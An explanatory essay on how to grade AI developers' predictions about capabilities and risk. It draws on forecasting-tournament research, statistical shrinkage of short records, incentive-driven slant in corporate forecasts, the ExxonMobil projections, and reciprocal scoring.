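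Past performance was still the best guide. For the last 98 questions of the 2019 tournament, predictions based on personal traits such as intelligence and thinking style correlated with people's accuracy at 0.21, while predictions based on past performance reached 0.48 to 0.55. In 2018, however, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better guide than their past accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved. The researchers took this as a sign that people who often revise their forecasts tend to be more accurate. A grader with few resolved predictions might check how readily a developer revises its published dates and probabilities, though nobody seems to have tested this on companies.

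Testing people directly may also save time. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein and colleagues develop an easily administered test that predicts more than 60 percent of the variation in people's forecasting performance in other settings. A company could give it to the staff who write its risk ratings. A good result would be evidence of general forecasting ability, but it wouldn't show that they understood a particular model.

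### Whether accuracy carries over

For AI developers, it matters most whether good calibration on predictions about the next few months carries over to predictions about catastrophe. In work published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that calibration carried over to some extent among political experts. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein's summary, experts' calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on long-term ones, and their calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. So someone who is well calibrated about one subject will probably be somewhat better calibrated than average about another.

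But Tetlock could check the answers to his long-term questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions, including how likely AI, nuclear war or a pandemic was to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the shorter-term questions have since resolved, and that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

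The institute could only check whether the more accurate forecasters had different beliefs about long-term risk from the rest, and they didn't. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for judging long-term risk, because nobody will know the outcomes for decades. If the best forecasters had all rated the risk from AI high, or all rated it low, that would have been a reason to agree with them.

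The check could also have missed a modest link. Suppose skill really correlates with beliefs about risk at 0.2, and people's rankings on two sets of 38 questions would correlate at 0.4. (Both correlations are invented.) Luck in the scores would reduce the measured correlation between skill and beliefs to about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 could easily be chance.

Under either explanation, a company's success at forecasting its models' test scores is, for now, little reason to put more trust in its estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The institute's next group of questions comes due in 2030 and should show whether forecasters who are accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight.

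### Insiders and outsiders

AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but in other fields, inside knowledge has improved predictions less than one might expect. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which doctors and other observers predicted whether medical trials would succeed. Doctors who had worked on a trial were slightly less accurate about it than independent observers, though the difference could be due to chance. In Tetlock's study, experts who thought a question was closer to their specialty were no better calibrated on it.

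Among the experts Tetlock studied, the more prominent ones tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Prominence here meant how often they advised officials, consulted for businesses and spoke to the media. The chief executives of AI companies do all of these things. They could be exceptions, but a grader has no reason to start by assuming they are.

An older collection of AI predictions gives a similar result. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and more than a third of all the predictions put the date 15 to 25 years after they were made. They could not compare most of the predictions with an outcome, so the similarity is evidence of a shared habit more than of equal accuracy.

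In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. They made different mistakes, though. The specialists did better on AI. For the results that AI systems actually achieved on four mathematics and language tests, they had given an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7 percent. On climate technology, the specialists did worse:

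| Question | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ that machines removed from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This helped them in AI, where progress was fast, and hurt them in climate technology, where it was slow. So the AI specialists' better results may reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI. The same could be true of AI developers, who have made most of their forecasts during years of rapid progress.

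Neither group's individual members beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. OpenAI used private data to forecast misbehavior, but its median error was the same as that of assuming no change. Redwood Research's Greenblatt, an outsider, also predicted more accurately than Amodei how soon AI would write 90 percent of the code. These are only two cases, and OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 show how accurate insiders can be about a quantity they measure themselves.

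The largest disagreement, over when artificial general intelligence will arrive, is still unresolved. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years, while a large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The definitions differ, and the survey's median was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's, so it isn't a very stable alternative. Leaders may be more optimistic because they have seen unreleased models. But people who think such AI is near are probably also more inclined to found AI companies, in which case some of the gap existed before they had any inside knowledge.

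A proper comparison would ask company staff and outsiders the same questions, with fixed resolution dates, and score both groups. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Such a survey would be fairly cheap, and questions that resolve within a few months would avoid much of the wait, though a company might not want its employees' private estimates to become public.

### Whose record it is

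OpenAI published the warning about GPT-2, but most of the seven people who signed it have left the company. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped found Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Miles Brundage has also left. If a grader assigns the warning to OpenAI, the company gets credit or blame for the judgment of people who now run its competitor. Assigning it to Anthropic gives that company a record from two years before it existed. Assigning it to both would count the same claims twice.

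The tournament studies mostly followed individuals, so their evidence that accuracy lasts applies mainly to individuals. This favors attributing a forecast to the person who made it rather than to their company. According to the same review of forecasting, colleagues with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. A chief executive's remark in an interview therefore can't stand for what the company's researchers believe.

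However, groups can be much more accurate than their members. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. A company that uses the median of its staff's estimates may therefore forecast well even if its chief executive doesn't. It could also keep forecasting well after several people leave.

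A grader should attribute each prediction to the person, team or company that produced it. Amodei's forecasts in interviews count toward his own record, even if he changes jobs. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior came from a written method, so they count toward the team's record for as long as it uses that method. An assurance that agents can't escape from a test environment counts toward the company's record, since it depends on budgets, contractors and security checks that no single forecaster controls.

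Dividing records this way makes them even shorter. Suppose a company has made 20 independent predictions, but people who have since left made 12 of them. In the example of A and B, the standard error is 0.036 for 20 predictions and 0.057 for the remaining eight, which is again larger than the gap of 0.04.

### Pulling a short record towards the average

Because luck makes up so much of a short record, a grader should move each forecaster's score part of the way towards the group's average. The adjusted score is

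w × (forecaster's own average) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of independent predictions, and k is the number at which the forecaster's own record and the group average should get equal weight. The value of k is the variance that luck adds to a single prediction divided by the variance in true skill across the group. In the example of A and B, luck has a standard deviation of 0.16. If true skill has a standard deviation of 0.04, then k is (0.16/0.04)², or 16.

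| Independent predictions | Weight on the forecaster's own record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 64 | 80% |
| 125 | 89% |

Suppose a company's 20 predictions have an average Brier score of 0.12, and comparable forecasters average 0.20 on similar questions. If the predictions are independent, the adjusted score is 0.156, which is still good. If their correlation is 0.3, they provide only as much information as about three independent predictions, and the adjusted score is 0.187. The adjustment then removes more than four-fifths of the company's apparent lead.

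Setting k to 16 is an assumption, but the tournaments suggest it is reasonable. In theory, the correlation between the two halves of a forecaster's record should roughly equal w for one half. In the tournaments that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, people averaged about seven questions per half in 2018 and 27 in 2019, and the correlations imply a k of roughly 11 to 23. The season-to-season correlations in the Good Judgment Project imply a stronger adjustment, moving a forecaster more than halfway to the average even after a season of more than 100 questions. This may be because the world and the forecasters change between seasons. AI has changed a great deal since 2019, so a grader should probably give old predictions less weight than recent ones.

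It is less clear which group to use. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so their average score and the spread of skill among them are both uncertain. Moving a score towards that average also preserves any error the companies share. If every chief executive predicts dates that are too early, a forecaster whose score is adjusted this way will look normal despite being wrong.

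A stricter grader could replace the group average with a trend line and assume that a developer forecasts no better than the trend until its record shows otherwise. That seems fair, because individuals seldom beat simple rules in the 2022 tournament. With k at 16, a developer whose predictions carry as much information as three independent ones would get credit for about a sixth of its measured lead over the trend.

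## Self-interest in what developers predict and how they grade it

Pulling a short record towards the average corrects for luck, but it doesn't help if a developer announces something other than what it believes. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces p + s, where s is a slant chosen for the audience. If the true chance is π, the expected Brier score is

π(1 − π) + (p − π + s)².

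The first term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the square of the sum of the forecaster's error in judgment (p − π) and the slant (s), and nobody can separate the two from the score alone. The table shows three forecasters of an event with a true chance of 0.7.

| Forecaster | Belief | Slant | Public forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, but exaggerates | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
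| Overconfident, but candid | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Far too skeptical, and exaggerates | 0.4 | +0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The skeptic who exaggerates has the worst judgment and is the least candid, but gets the best score because the exaggeration happens to cancel the error in judgment. For the same reason, an AI executive who privately expected slow progress in 2024 but promised investors fast progress would have looked perceptive.

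More predictions don't solve this. After a thousand of them a grader would know p + s very precisely and still not know p.

A constant bias does little harm once people know about it. If a manager always forecasts a company's earnings three cents a share too low, investors can add three cents and get the exact figure. A manager who is off by two cents in a random direction is more accurate but less useful. Gilles Hilary, Charles Hsu and Rencheng Wang, whose study HKUST (2016) summarizes, found that consistency makes managers' forecasts more influential with investors.

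A slant of unknown size does more damage than a known one, because listeners have to discount every prediction the developer announces. Suppose a developer's beliefs about a date vary with a standard deviation of two years, and its slant varies independently with the same standard deviation. Listeners should then move only half as far towards the announced date as they would if they knew it was candid.

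### Which way the interests pull

| Claim | What the developer may gain |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI will arrive soon | Money from investors, and staff who want to work on it |
| Powerful AI is further away | Less alarm among the public and regulators, and fewer new competitors |
| The risk is low | Permission to launch, and customers' confidence |
| The risk is high | A reputation for building powerful models, and support for rules that also bind rivals |

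People most often suspect developers of naming dates that are too early. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that powerful AI would be built in late 2026 or early 2027. In *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, the programmer Simon Willison said he tends to ignore such statements, especially from AI companies that are "both raising money and trying to influence US technical policy". He took Clark more seriously than most because of Clark's long-running newsletter.

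Willison also quotes Clark's promise that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" in 2025 about how quickly powerful AI was arriving. This suggests that they had been less forthright before, and that some of their earlier slant was towards *later* dates. An outsider who automatically adds two years to every date Anthropic predicts could therefore be correcting in the wrong direction.

A developer gains most from its statements about risk when it warns about models it hasn't released and reassures people about the ones it sells. OpenAI and Anthropic have done both. But an honest company would do the same if its models were becoming more dangerous and its current safeguards were adequate, so the pattern doesn't show that either company is insincere.

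Critics accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt when it withheld GPT-2. Withholding the model presumably attracted more attention than releasing it would have, and the delay cost little because OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2. But if OpenAI had only wanted to look powerful, it would have had no reason to report nine months later that part of its warning had been too strong. Its staff may well have been both worried about misuse and pleased with the attention, so the accusation is at most partly right.

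### How a developer can improve its own record

A developer can most easily serve its own interests by choosing what to predict and when. Forecasting is optional for companies in other industries too. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) studied 600 US firms that issued a forecast of their annual earnings between 1996 and 2000, and 62 percent did so in only one of the five years. A firm can stay silent until it has something it wants investors to hear. An AI developer can similarly wait to predict that "upcoming" models will cross a threshold until it is already testing one that might.

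A forecaster can also choose predictions to improve their score on a particular measure. Suppose someone has made ten forecasts of 80 percent and nine came true, which makes them look underconfident. If they add an 80 percent forecast of something that certainly won't happen, nine of 11 will have come true, or 82 percent, and they will look almost perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score worsens from 0.10 to 0.15, which is a good reason not to judge anyone by calibration alone. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) describes a more general result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. A forecaster who knows nothing about what causes the events can achieve almost perfect calibration by randomizing their forecasts in a suitably complicated way.

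Vague forecasts can't be scored, so they can't hurt a forecaster's record. Rogers and Stocken used only forecasts that gave a number or a range, and acknowledged that this excluded a substantial share of managers' forecasts. Their example of a vague forecast is "we are bullish about earnings this year", for which nobody can calculate an error. AI developers' forecasts are probably vague more often than managers' are.

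A company can also state the same forecast with different degrees of confidence. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote on its website that it "expected" powerful AI by early 2027, but in its submission to the US government it wrote only that such systems "could" emerge that soon.

Suppose a grader reads the website's "expect" as a probability of 0.7 and the submission's "could" as 0.3, both for the same deadline. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the website gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the submission gets 0.09, where lower is better. If it does arrive, the scores swap. The two statements average 0.29 either way, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but a company that later quotes only the better one will always score 0.09.

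The two statements are consistent, since anyone who expects something also thinks it could happen. Officials got the weaker version, which doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic exaggerated to frighten them into acting. The company may have reviewed the formal document more carefully, or it may have wanted the website to impress a wider audience. The firmer version also gave a date by which it could be proved wrong, and a company interested only in publicity might have avoided giving one.

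After a deadline passes, a developer can narrow the claim, as Amodei did by taking "the code" to mean the code of many teams at Anthropic and some other companies. Suppose a forecast has five plausible readings, each with a 30 percent chance of coming true. If the readings were independent, the chance that at least one came true would be 83 percent. Real readings overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 30 percent.

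Some forecasters can change the outcome they predict. Rogers and Stocken cite evidence that managers issue an earnings forecast and then adjust their accounts to match it. OpenAI had even more freedom with its target of an automated research intern, which it defined and measured itself. Working to meet a public target is honest, but success then shows more about the company's ability to carry out its plans than about its foresight.

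An outside judge removes some of these opportunities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. This would help prevent developers from judging their own predictions too favorably or revising their claims afterward, but they could still choose which predictions to publish.

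### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

Researchers can measure a company's slant directly if its private forecasts become public. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes did this for an oil company in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023). They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's staff and found temperature projections in 12 of them. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were published papers from 1985 to 2003. Together they contained 16 projections, 12 of them from models that the company's scientists had built or run.

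The researchers compared each of the 16 projections with the warming that followed, up to 2019. Ten were statistically consistent with it, and 12 were when the researchers allowed for differences between expected and actual greenhouse gas levels. They also calculated skill scores, using no change in temperature as the baseline.

| | ExxonMobil's projections | Independent projections |
|---|---|---|
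| Number | 16 | 18 |
| Average warming predicted per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

The 12 projections from the company's own models averaged 72 to 75 percent, depending on the measure, slightly higher than the full set of 16. Its scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect.

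The company's leaders spoke in public as though they had no such projections. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate forecasts rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a temperature difference of 1.3°C between those two levels.

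In terms of the belief-plus-slant model, the scientists' errors were small, but the slant in the company's public statements was large. A grader who saw only those statements would have concluded that the company knew very little about the climate.

The study has some weaknesses. "No change" is an easy baseline to beat for a quantity that keeps rising, so the comparison with independent scientists is better evidence of skill than the 67 percent figure. The memos show what scientists told managers, which may differ from what Raymond or Tillerson believed, and the latest memo was written 14 years before Raymond's remark. Much of the knowledge wasn't secret, because the five papers were public. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against them. However, their statistical method comes from earlier work on academic models,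 and others can repeat it.

A similar study of an AI developer would need dated internal estimates, such as the probability of a serious incident that staff discussed before a launch. It would be most informative about assurances of safety, where the developer, like ExxonMobil, has an interest in understating risk.

### How investors treat companies' forecasts

Researchers usually can't see private forecasts, but they can check whether forecast errors match the forecasters' incentives. Rogers and Stocken compared each firm's first forecast of its annual earnings with the earnings it later reported, using 955 forecasts made on average about six months before the year ended. They also estimated how hard each firm's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts. When earnings are hard to predict, investors can't easily tell a slanted forecast from an honest mistake.

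When a slant was hard to detect, firms in financial trouble made more optimistic forecasts than healthy firms, and their managers had reason to persuade investors that recovery was coming. Firms in industries with few competitors made more pessimistic forecasts under the same conditions, which might discourage others from entering the market. Managers in both groups seem to have taken advantage of uncertainty to slant their forecasts.

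By the same logic, we should expect AI developers to slant their claims about distant dates and rare catastrophes the most, because outsiders are least able to check those. The earnings data don't prove that managers slant their forecasts deliberately, though. Rogers and Stocken measured errors rather than beliefs, and managers of a failing firm may sincerely believe in their rescue plan.

Investors discounted good news for bias by about the right amount on the day of the forecast. They initially took bad news at face value, although it was no less biased, and corrected their mistake later.

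Ng, Tuna and Verdi (2013), in *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News*, used US forecasts from 1996 to 2008 to test whether a manager's record affects how investors respond to the manager's forecasts. Suppose investors expect earnings of five cents a share and a manager correctly forecasts ten. Investors who trust the manager will raise their estimate to ten immediately, while those who don't might raise it only to seven, and the share price will then drift upwards as better evidence arrives.

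Prices drifted in the three months after the forecasts. Shares with the best news outperformed shares with the worst by 4.6 percentage points, after adjustment for the market. Investors reacted more strongly at first to managers whose past forecasts had been accurate, and the later drift for those managers was about three points smaller. So investors use track records, but they seem to distrust managers with poor ones slightly too much.

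AI developers face weaker checks on their predictions than managers who forecast company earnings. An auditor checks a company's reported earnings, usually within a year of the forecast, and US law does not protect a manager who knowingly issues a false forecast. In a theoretical model that Rogers and Stocken describe, a manager will nearly always tell the truth if the later report is informative enough, the manager is patient, and investors judge the record over a long enough period. No auditor checks an AI leader's claim that powerful AI will arrive in two years, and the leader may have raised money before the two years are up.

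### When forecasters care about their reputation

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that wanting a reputation for accuracy doesn't generally make a forecaster honest. Suppose the public expects powerful AI in 2035, and a forecaster's private evidence alone points to 2027. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 2031, halfway between them.

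Listeners who assume the forecaster is honest will infer from a forecast of 2031 that the private evidence pointed to 2027. But the forecaster thinks 2031 is the likeliest date, so evidence that pointed to 2027 will probably look poor in hindsight. If the forecaster announces 2033 instead, listeners will infer that the evidence pointed to 2031 and will probably be more impressed. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed therefore has a reason to move the forecast towards the consensus.

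Once listeners in the model understand this, they trust only the direction of the forecast, not the exact number. Here, they can infer only that the forecaster has seen evidence for a date earlier than 2035. A forecaster who cares about their reputation may therefore be able to credibly communicate only vague statements about fast progress.

Competition has the opposite effect. If most of the attention goes to whoever is most accurate, a forecaster gains more from being right alone than from being right with everyone else. The forecaster in the example might then announce 2029.

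Marinovic and colleagues estimated which effect was stronger in 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that Business Week published from 1972 to 2004. Forecasters who cared only about accuracy would have given their private information a weight of 0.13 and the public consensus the rest. The actual weight on private information was 0.27, about twice as much, so the forecasters exaggerated how far they differed from the consensus. Overconfidence would produce the same result, and honest disagreement about starting assumptions would partly produce it too.

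Neither effect makes forecasts too optimistic on average, because the direction of each depends on whether a forecaster's private evidence is above or below the consensus. If AI executives consistently predict dates that are too early, something else must explain it, such as a shared mistake or an interest in giving early dates. Marinovic and colleagues review evidence of a similar interest in optimism among stock analysts, whose employers often want business from the companies the analysts assess. Among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones had more successful careers.

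In a laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This fits the theory, since forecasters have less to imitate when consensus is weak. The result is mildly encouraging for AI, where there is hardly any consensus, but the experiment concerned only reputation, and executives who need investors have other reasons to slant their predictions.

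### Telling candor from judgment

A grader can look for cases where a developer's interests would lead it to say or do one thing and its beliefs another. A statement against the developer's own interest is one such case. Suppose a candid company would admit a mistake 80 percent of the time and a biased company would admit it 20 percent of the time. An admission then multiplies the odds that the company is candid by four. Anthropic's withdrawal of its hopeful account of the break-ins is this kind of evidence.

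But a statement that hurts a company in one way may help it in another. A warning about a model, for example, may put off some customers but also advertise how powerful the model is. If the slanted company has such a reason to make the admission and would do so 60 percent of the time, a candid company is only 1.3 times as likely to make it.

Investors who trust bad news can easily misjudge a forecaster's self-interest. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Stocken said that managers are as likely to manipulate bad-news forecasts as good ones. Kiplinger's *Bad News on Earnings?* reports Helen Hurwitz's finding that bad-news forecasts were more likely than good-news ones to overestimate earnings. Managers apparently admitted that the news was bad but understated how bad. An AI developer that discloses an incident may also understate it, so a grader should check whether later accounts are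 worse.

Comparing a company's private and public forecasts measures slant more directly, because the slant is the difference between them. Zuckerberg's remark to his staff that agents had improved more slowly than expected is a small example, and the ExxonMobil memos are a much better one. Such documents usually become public only through leaks, lawsuits or voluntary disclosure, often decades later. Employees who expect a leak may also write with the public in mind.

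Self-interest can also make developers more optimistic in private. A leader who tells investors every week that powerful AI is two years away may come to believe it. The leader's private and public forecasts will then agree, and what began as a slant in public statements will have become an error of judgment.

Anonymous surveys could provide private forecasts sooner. Marinovic and colleagues compared Business Week's named forecasts with an anonymous survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. If forecasters exaggerate to stand out, the anonymous forecasts should have been closer together, but they were more spread out. According to people in the industry, forecasters often give the anonymous survey the same forecasts they have already prepared for publication. An anonymous survey of AI company staff might have the same problem if employees repeated their company's official view.

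Money is harder to fake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats investment as a set of informed bets by people with "skin in the game". Suppose a company can buy extra computing power that will bring a gain G if AI improves quickly and a loss L if it doesn't. Buying makes sense if the company's probability of rapid improvement, p, satisfies

p > L/(L + G).

If the gain is nine times the loss, the company should buy whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 10 percent, so the purchase is only weak evidence of confidence. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Amodei said that buying for tenfold growth and getting fivefold could bankrupt Anthropic, so he could be 80 percent sure of tenfold growth and still be cautious. To infer a company's beliefs from its spending, an outsider has to know what the company would gain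 and lose. The outsider also has to know whose money it is, since executives who spend their investors' money risk less than the full loss.

The corresponding test for warnings is whether a company delays a model at a large loss to itself. A company that doesn't believe its own warning will still delay a model if it gains more in publicity or political benefit than it loses. A delay is therefore good evidence of sincerity only when the company loses more than an insincere company could hope to gain. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably meets that condition, because the company gave up a planned release of its next top model. OpenAI lost much less by delaying GPT-2, so that delay is weaker evidence of what it believed.

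However, outsiders rarely know how much a company gives up by delaying a release. A company may announce a delay for safety when the model is also too expensive to run or wasn't going to be ready anyway. Even a sincere delay shows only that the company believed its warning. If GPT-2 was as harmless as later evidence suggests, OpenAI could have been sincere in 2019 and still have misjudged the danger.

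## Predictions with no clear outcome and ways to make them gradable

A grader can't score some of a developer's predictions, even when the developer is candid and has a long record. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Undefined terms | Legg's 50 percent chance of "artificial general intelligence" within three years |
| No date | OpenAI's 2019 list of ways people might misuse models like GPT-2 |
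| A condition that nobody met | Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons, which applied only if developers added no guardrails |
| Harm that nobody can observe | A claim that spies will use a model and keep it secret |
| A warning that prevents the harm | A claim that a model will break into hospitals, which leads the hospitals to fix their software |
| An outcome decades away, or fatal to the grader | A 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 |

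Better wording can fix undefined terms and missing dates, but it can't fix the other grading problems. Suppose a developer correctly sees a 60 percent chance of an attack, and its warning leads to precautions that cut the chance to 10 percent. Its expected Brier score is then 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50 percent. GPT-2's quiet year may or may not have been such a case. Extinction forecasts are even harder to grade, because no one would be left to score them if extinction happened, so a forecast of zero percent will have a perfect score whenever anyone can check it.

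### Nearer events and similar cases

When a predicted risk is too distant to score, one substitute is to score predictions of a nearer event that bears on it. People who disagree about the distant risk each give a probability for the nearer event, and once the outcome is known, everyone shifts towards the view under which it was more likely. For example, someone might be evenly split between the view that AI is very dangerous and the view that it isn't. If some event next year has a 60 percent chance under the first view and a 20 percent chance under the second, seeing it happen should raise their confidence in the first view from 50 to 75 percent. If the chances are 30 and 25 percent, their confidence should rise only to about 55 percent.

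A nearer event helps grade a long-run prediction only if the rival views disagree about it, and such events are hard to find. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". A proxy can also measure the wrong thing. For example, novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than novices without it, although written virology tests had seemed a reasonable proxy for whether AI could help a novice make a weapon.

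When a warning may have prevented the harm it predicted, a grader can look for similar cases where nobody took the precaution. One example is the contractors' chats with Anthropic's models while the biological filters were off. If dangerous answers were no more common in those chats than in filtered ones, the filters were probably not preventing much among people like those contractors, who are a poor substitute for people who want to build a weapon.

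Developers also don't choose at random which models to protect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the same problem with COVID-19 mask mandates. A forecaster who was sure that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths in a country with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Suppose an AI developer adds safeguards only to models that would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of serious misuse, and its other models have a 1 percent chance. If safeguards halve the chance, the protected models are still five times as likely to be seriously misused as the others, and a careless grader would conclude that safeguards are harmful.

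The researchers' solution is to ask for two forecasts of the same outcome, one for the world as it is and one that assumes somebody takes the precaution immediately. The difference between the forecasts is the precaution's estimated effect. At most one of the two situations will happen, so this estimate can never be checked against what happened, and the grader needs another way to reward accuracy.

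### Scoring forecasters against each other

Their method, reciprocal scoring, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Ask both groups the same question.
3. Pay each person according to how close their answer is to the median answer of the other group.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can produce honest forecasts if they know that one of them always does serious work. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so they could win with the least work by all saying zero. But if Bob and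 Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too to match her.

In a more general model, forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize. The best answer for them is

(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π),

where α is how much they care about being right and π is the size of the prize. If they expect the others to reach the same estimate, they simply report it. If they expect the others to be wrong, they have a reason to misreport. A scientist at an AI company might put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent but expect the other group to say 2 percent. If π is three times α, the scientist will answer 4 percent.

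Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did have answers, such as what the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 case counts would be less than four weeks later. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In the table, an error of zero represents the control group's average, and lower is better.

| Who won the prizes | People | Median error | Median time |
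|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of a random draw (control) | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Those with the best accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against reality, and both worked better than a random draw. Scoring against reality was slightly better on a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened. That isn't possible with an unanswerable question, so each group would only be predicting the other's forecasts.

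A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Some later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low position of bans on large gatherings. It gave less support to the single policy the forecasters ranked highest, a three-week stay-at-home order, although the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

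The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could later be checked. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. So skilled people can make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for it. In a later anonymous survey, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though by only 15 percent on average.

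For AI risk, which developers score well would depend largely on the choice of panel, and nobody can say yet which panel is right. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, while a panel of superforecasters says 1 percent and a panel of AI specialists says 8 percent (invented numbers). The developer's squared error is about 20 times larger against the superforecasters than against the specialists.

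Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore secret information, because the other group doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups, which make it likely that someone will find even obscure information. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding an unreleased model's test results, however large their group is. A developer's staff would therefore learn to leave out the information that makes their forecasts most valuable.

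### Two public records and their rules

The best public records avoid most of these problems because their predictions resolve soon. The State of AI Report tries to give each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. It never edits the original wording, and it publishes a reason for each prediction it grades as a hit, a partial hit or a miss.

A partial hit is a forecast that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of the event. This definition leaves a lot of room for judgment. The ten forecasts made in 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The hit rate for that year is 20 percent if partial hits count for nothing, 45 percent if they count for half, and 70 percent if they count in full. The report's staff grade the forecasts and tell readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

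Because the verdicts are public, readers can also see which kinds of forecasts tend to miss. In an analysis of the 59 forecasts from 2018 to 2024, those about industry scored 75 percent with half credit, while geopolitics and investment each scored 38 percent, on only four forecasts apiece. Many of the forecasts that missed came true after their deadlines. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened only later. The main weakness of the forecasts is that they don't include probabilities.

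The AI Futures Project had a harder task because its AI 2027 scenario is a story about superintelligence that nobody can grade yet. The group used the early chapters as a proxy, dividing the actual pace of change by the predicted pace for each measurable prediction about 2025. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

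The group had to choose weights to combine these results. Averaging across categories gave a pace of 58 to 66 percent, which the group summarized as roughly 65. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The group preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central. That is a sensible reason, and the choice made the scenario look worse, but the weighting changes the projected dates by months. Events that the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would arrive around December 2027 at 65 percent of the scenario's pace and around May 2027 at 84 percent.

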